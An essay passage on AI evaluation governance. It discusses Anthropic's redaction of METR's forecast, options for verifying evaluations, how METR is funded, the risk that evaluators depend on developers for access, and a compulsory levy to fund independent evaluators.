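The redactions damage METR's forecast most. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more information. A government deciding how urgently to act would want to study the evidence on these obstacles, but Anthropic removed the analysis of it.

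Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and praises OpenAI for publishing month-by-month results on real research tasks. The comparison is not entirely fair to Anthropic, which published less but let an outsider examine the data and disagree with the company. OpenAI took its own measurements, and readers cannot verify them. Readers also cannot see the basis for the outsider's verdict on Anthropic's data.

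Others could check METR's work without publishing the evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could examine it and report whether it reached the same conclusions, or Anthropic could give the full report to a government body that can keep secrets. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company. Each extra reader increases the risk of a leak, but showing the report to a few officials with security clearances would add much less risk than publishing it, and they could act on what they learned.

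### Who pays the evaluators

In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is nearly five times CAISI's funding for the year, although donors may spread their commitments over a longer period. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) announced an earlier grant of about $17 million from a group of philanthropic donors.

METR's *Featured Research* states that the group accepts no payment for assessing risks. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, which credit rating agencies have and the auditors in Gujarat had. But developers have given METR free access to their models and free tokens, the units of text they normally charge for.

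Free tokens can be worth a lot of money. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. As an illustration, if ten evaluators used that much for 250 days a year, their usage would cost $6 million, though METR may use far less. METR has $71 million in commitments, so it could probably pay for this itself. It also has a policy of disclosing unavoidable conflicts of interest in its assessments.

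An evaluator who loses one donor can look for another, but only Anthropic can let her study Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators, so each could pick a more agreeable one next time. An evaluator who wants to keep her access may therefore soften a criticism even if she takes no fee. METR's critical reviews suggest that it has resisted this pressure so far, but a less established group might find that harder.

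Anthropic requires its embedded evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire looks more commercial. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A contractor can be very useful to a developer that wants to find its own mistakes, but the public has less reason to rely on the contractor's reassurance.

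Each source of money solves some of these problems:

| Who pays | Conflict this removes | Conflict this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | None | The evaluator may try to please the client |
| Donors | Dependence on the developer's fees | The developer controls access, and donors may prefer some findings |
| Taxpayers | Dependence on fees and donors | Politicians can apply pressure, and access may still depend on agreement |
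| A shared fund that assigns evaluators | Dependence on one developer's fees, and the developer's choice of evaluator | Developers may influence the fund, and a fixed fee does not reward careful work |

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined philanthropic donors to create an AI Safety Fund of more than 10 million dollars for independent research, including work on better evaluations. Contributions are voluntary, so a developer can let its competitors pay, just as each of the 200 software buyers could let the others pay.

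A compulsory levy would prevent that. If frontier developers together earned 100 billion dollars a year (an invented figure), a levy of 0.1 percent would raise 100 million dollars, more than METR's recent commitments. An independent board could assign evaluators at random and send a second team to repeat some of the work, as in the Gujarat experiment. Two careful teams might still disagree about something like research speed. The board would also need legal power to require access, or a developer could pay the levy and still refuse to let evaluators in.
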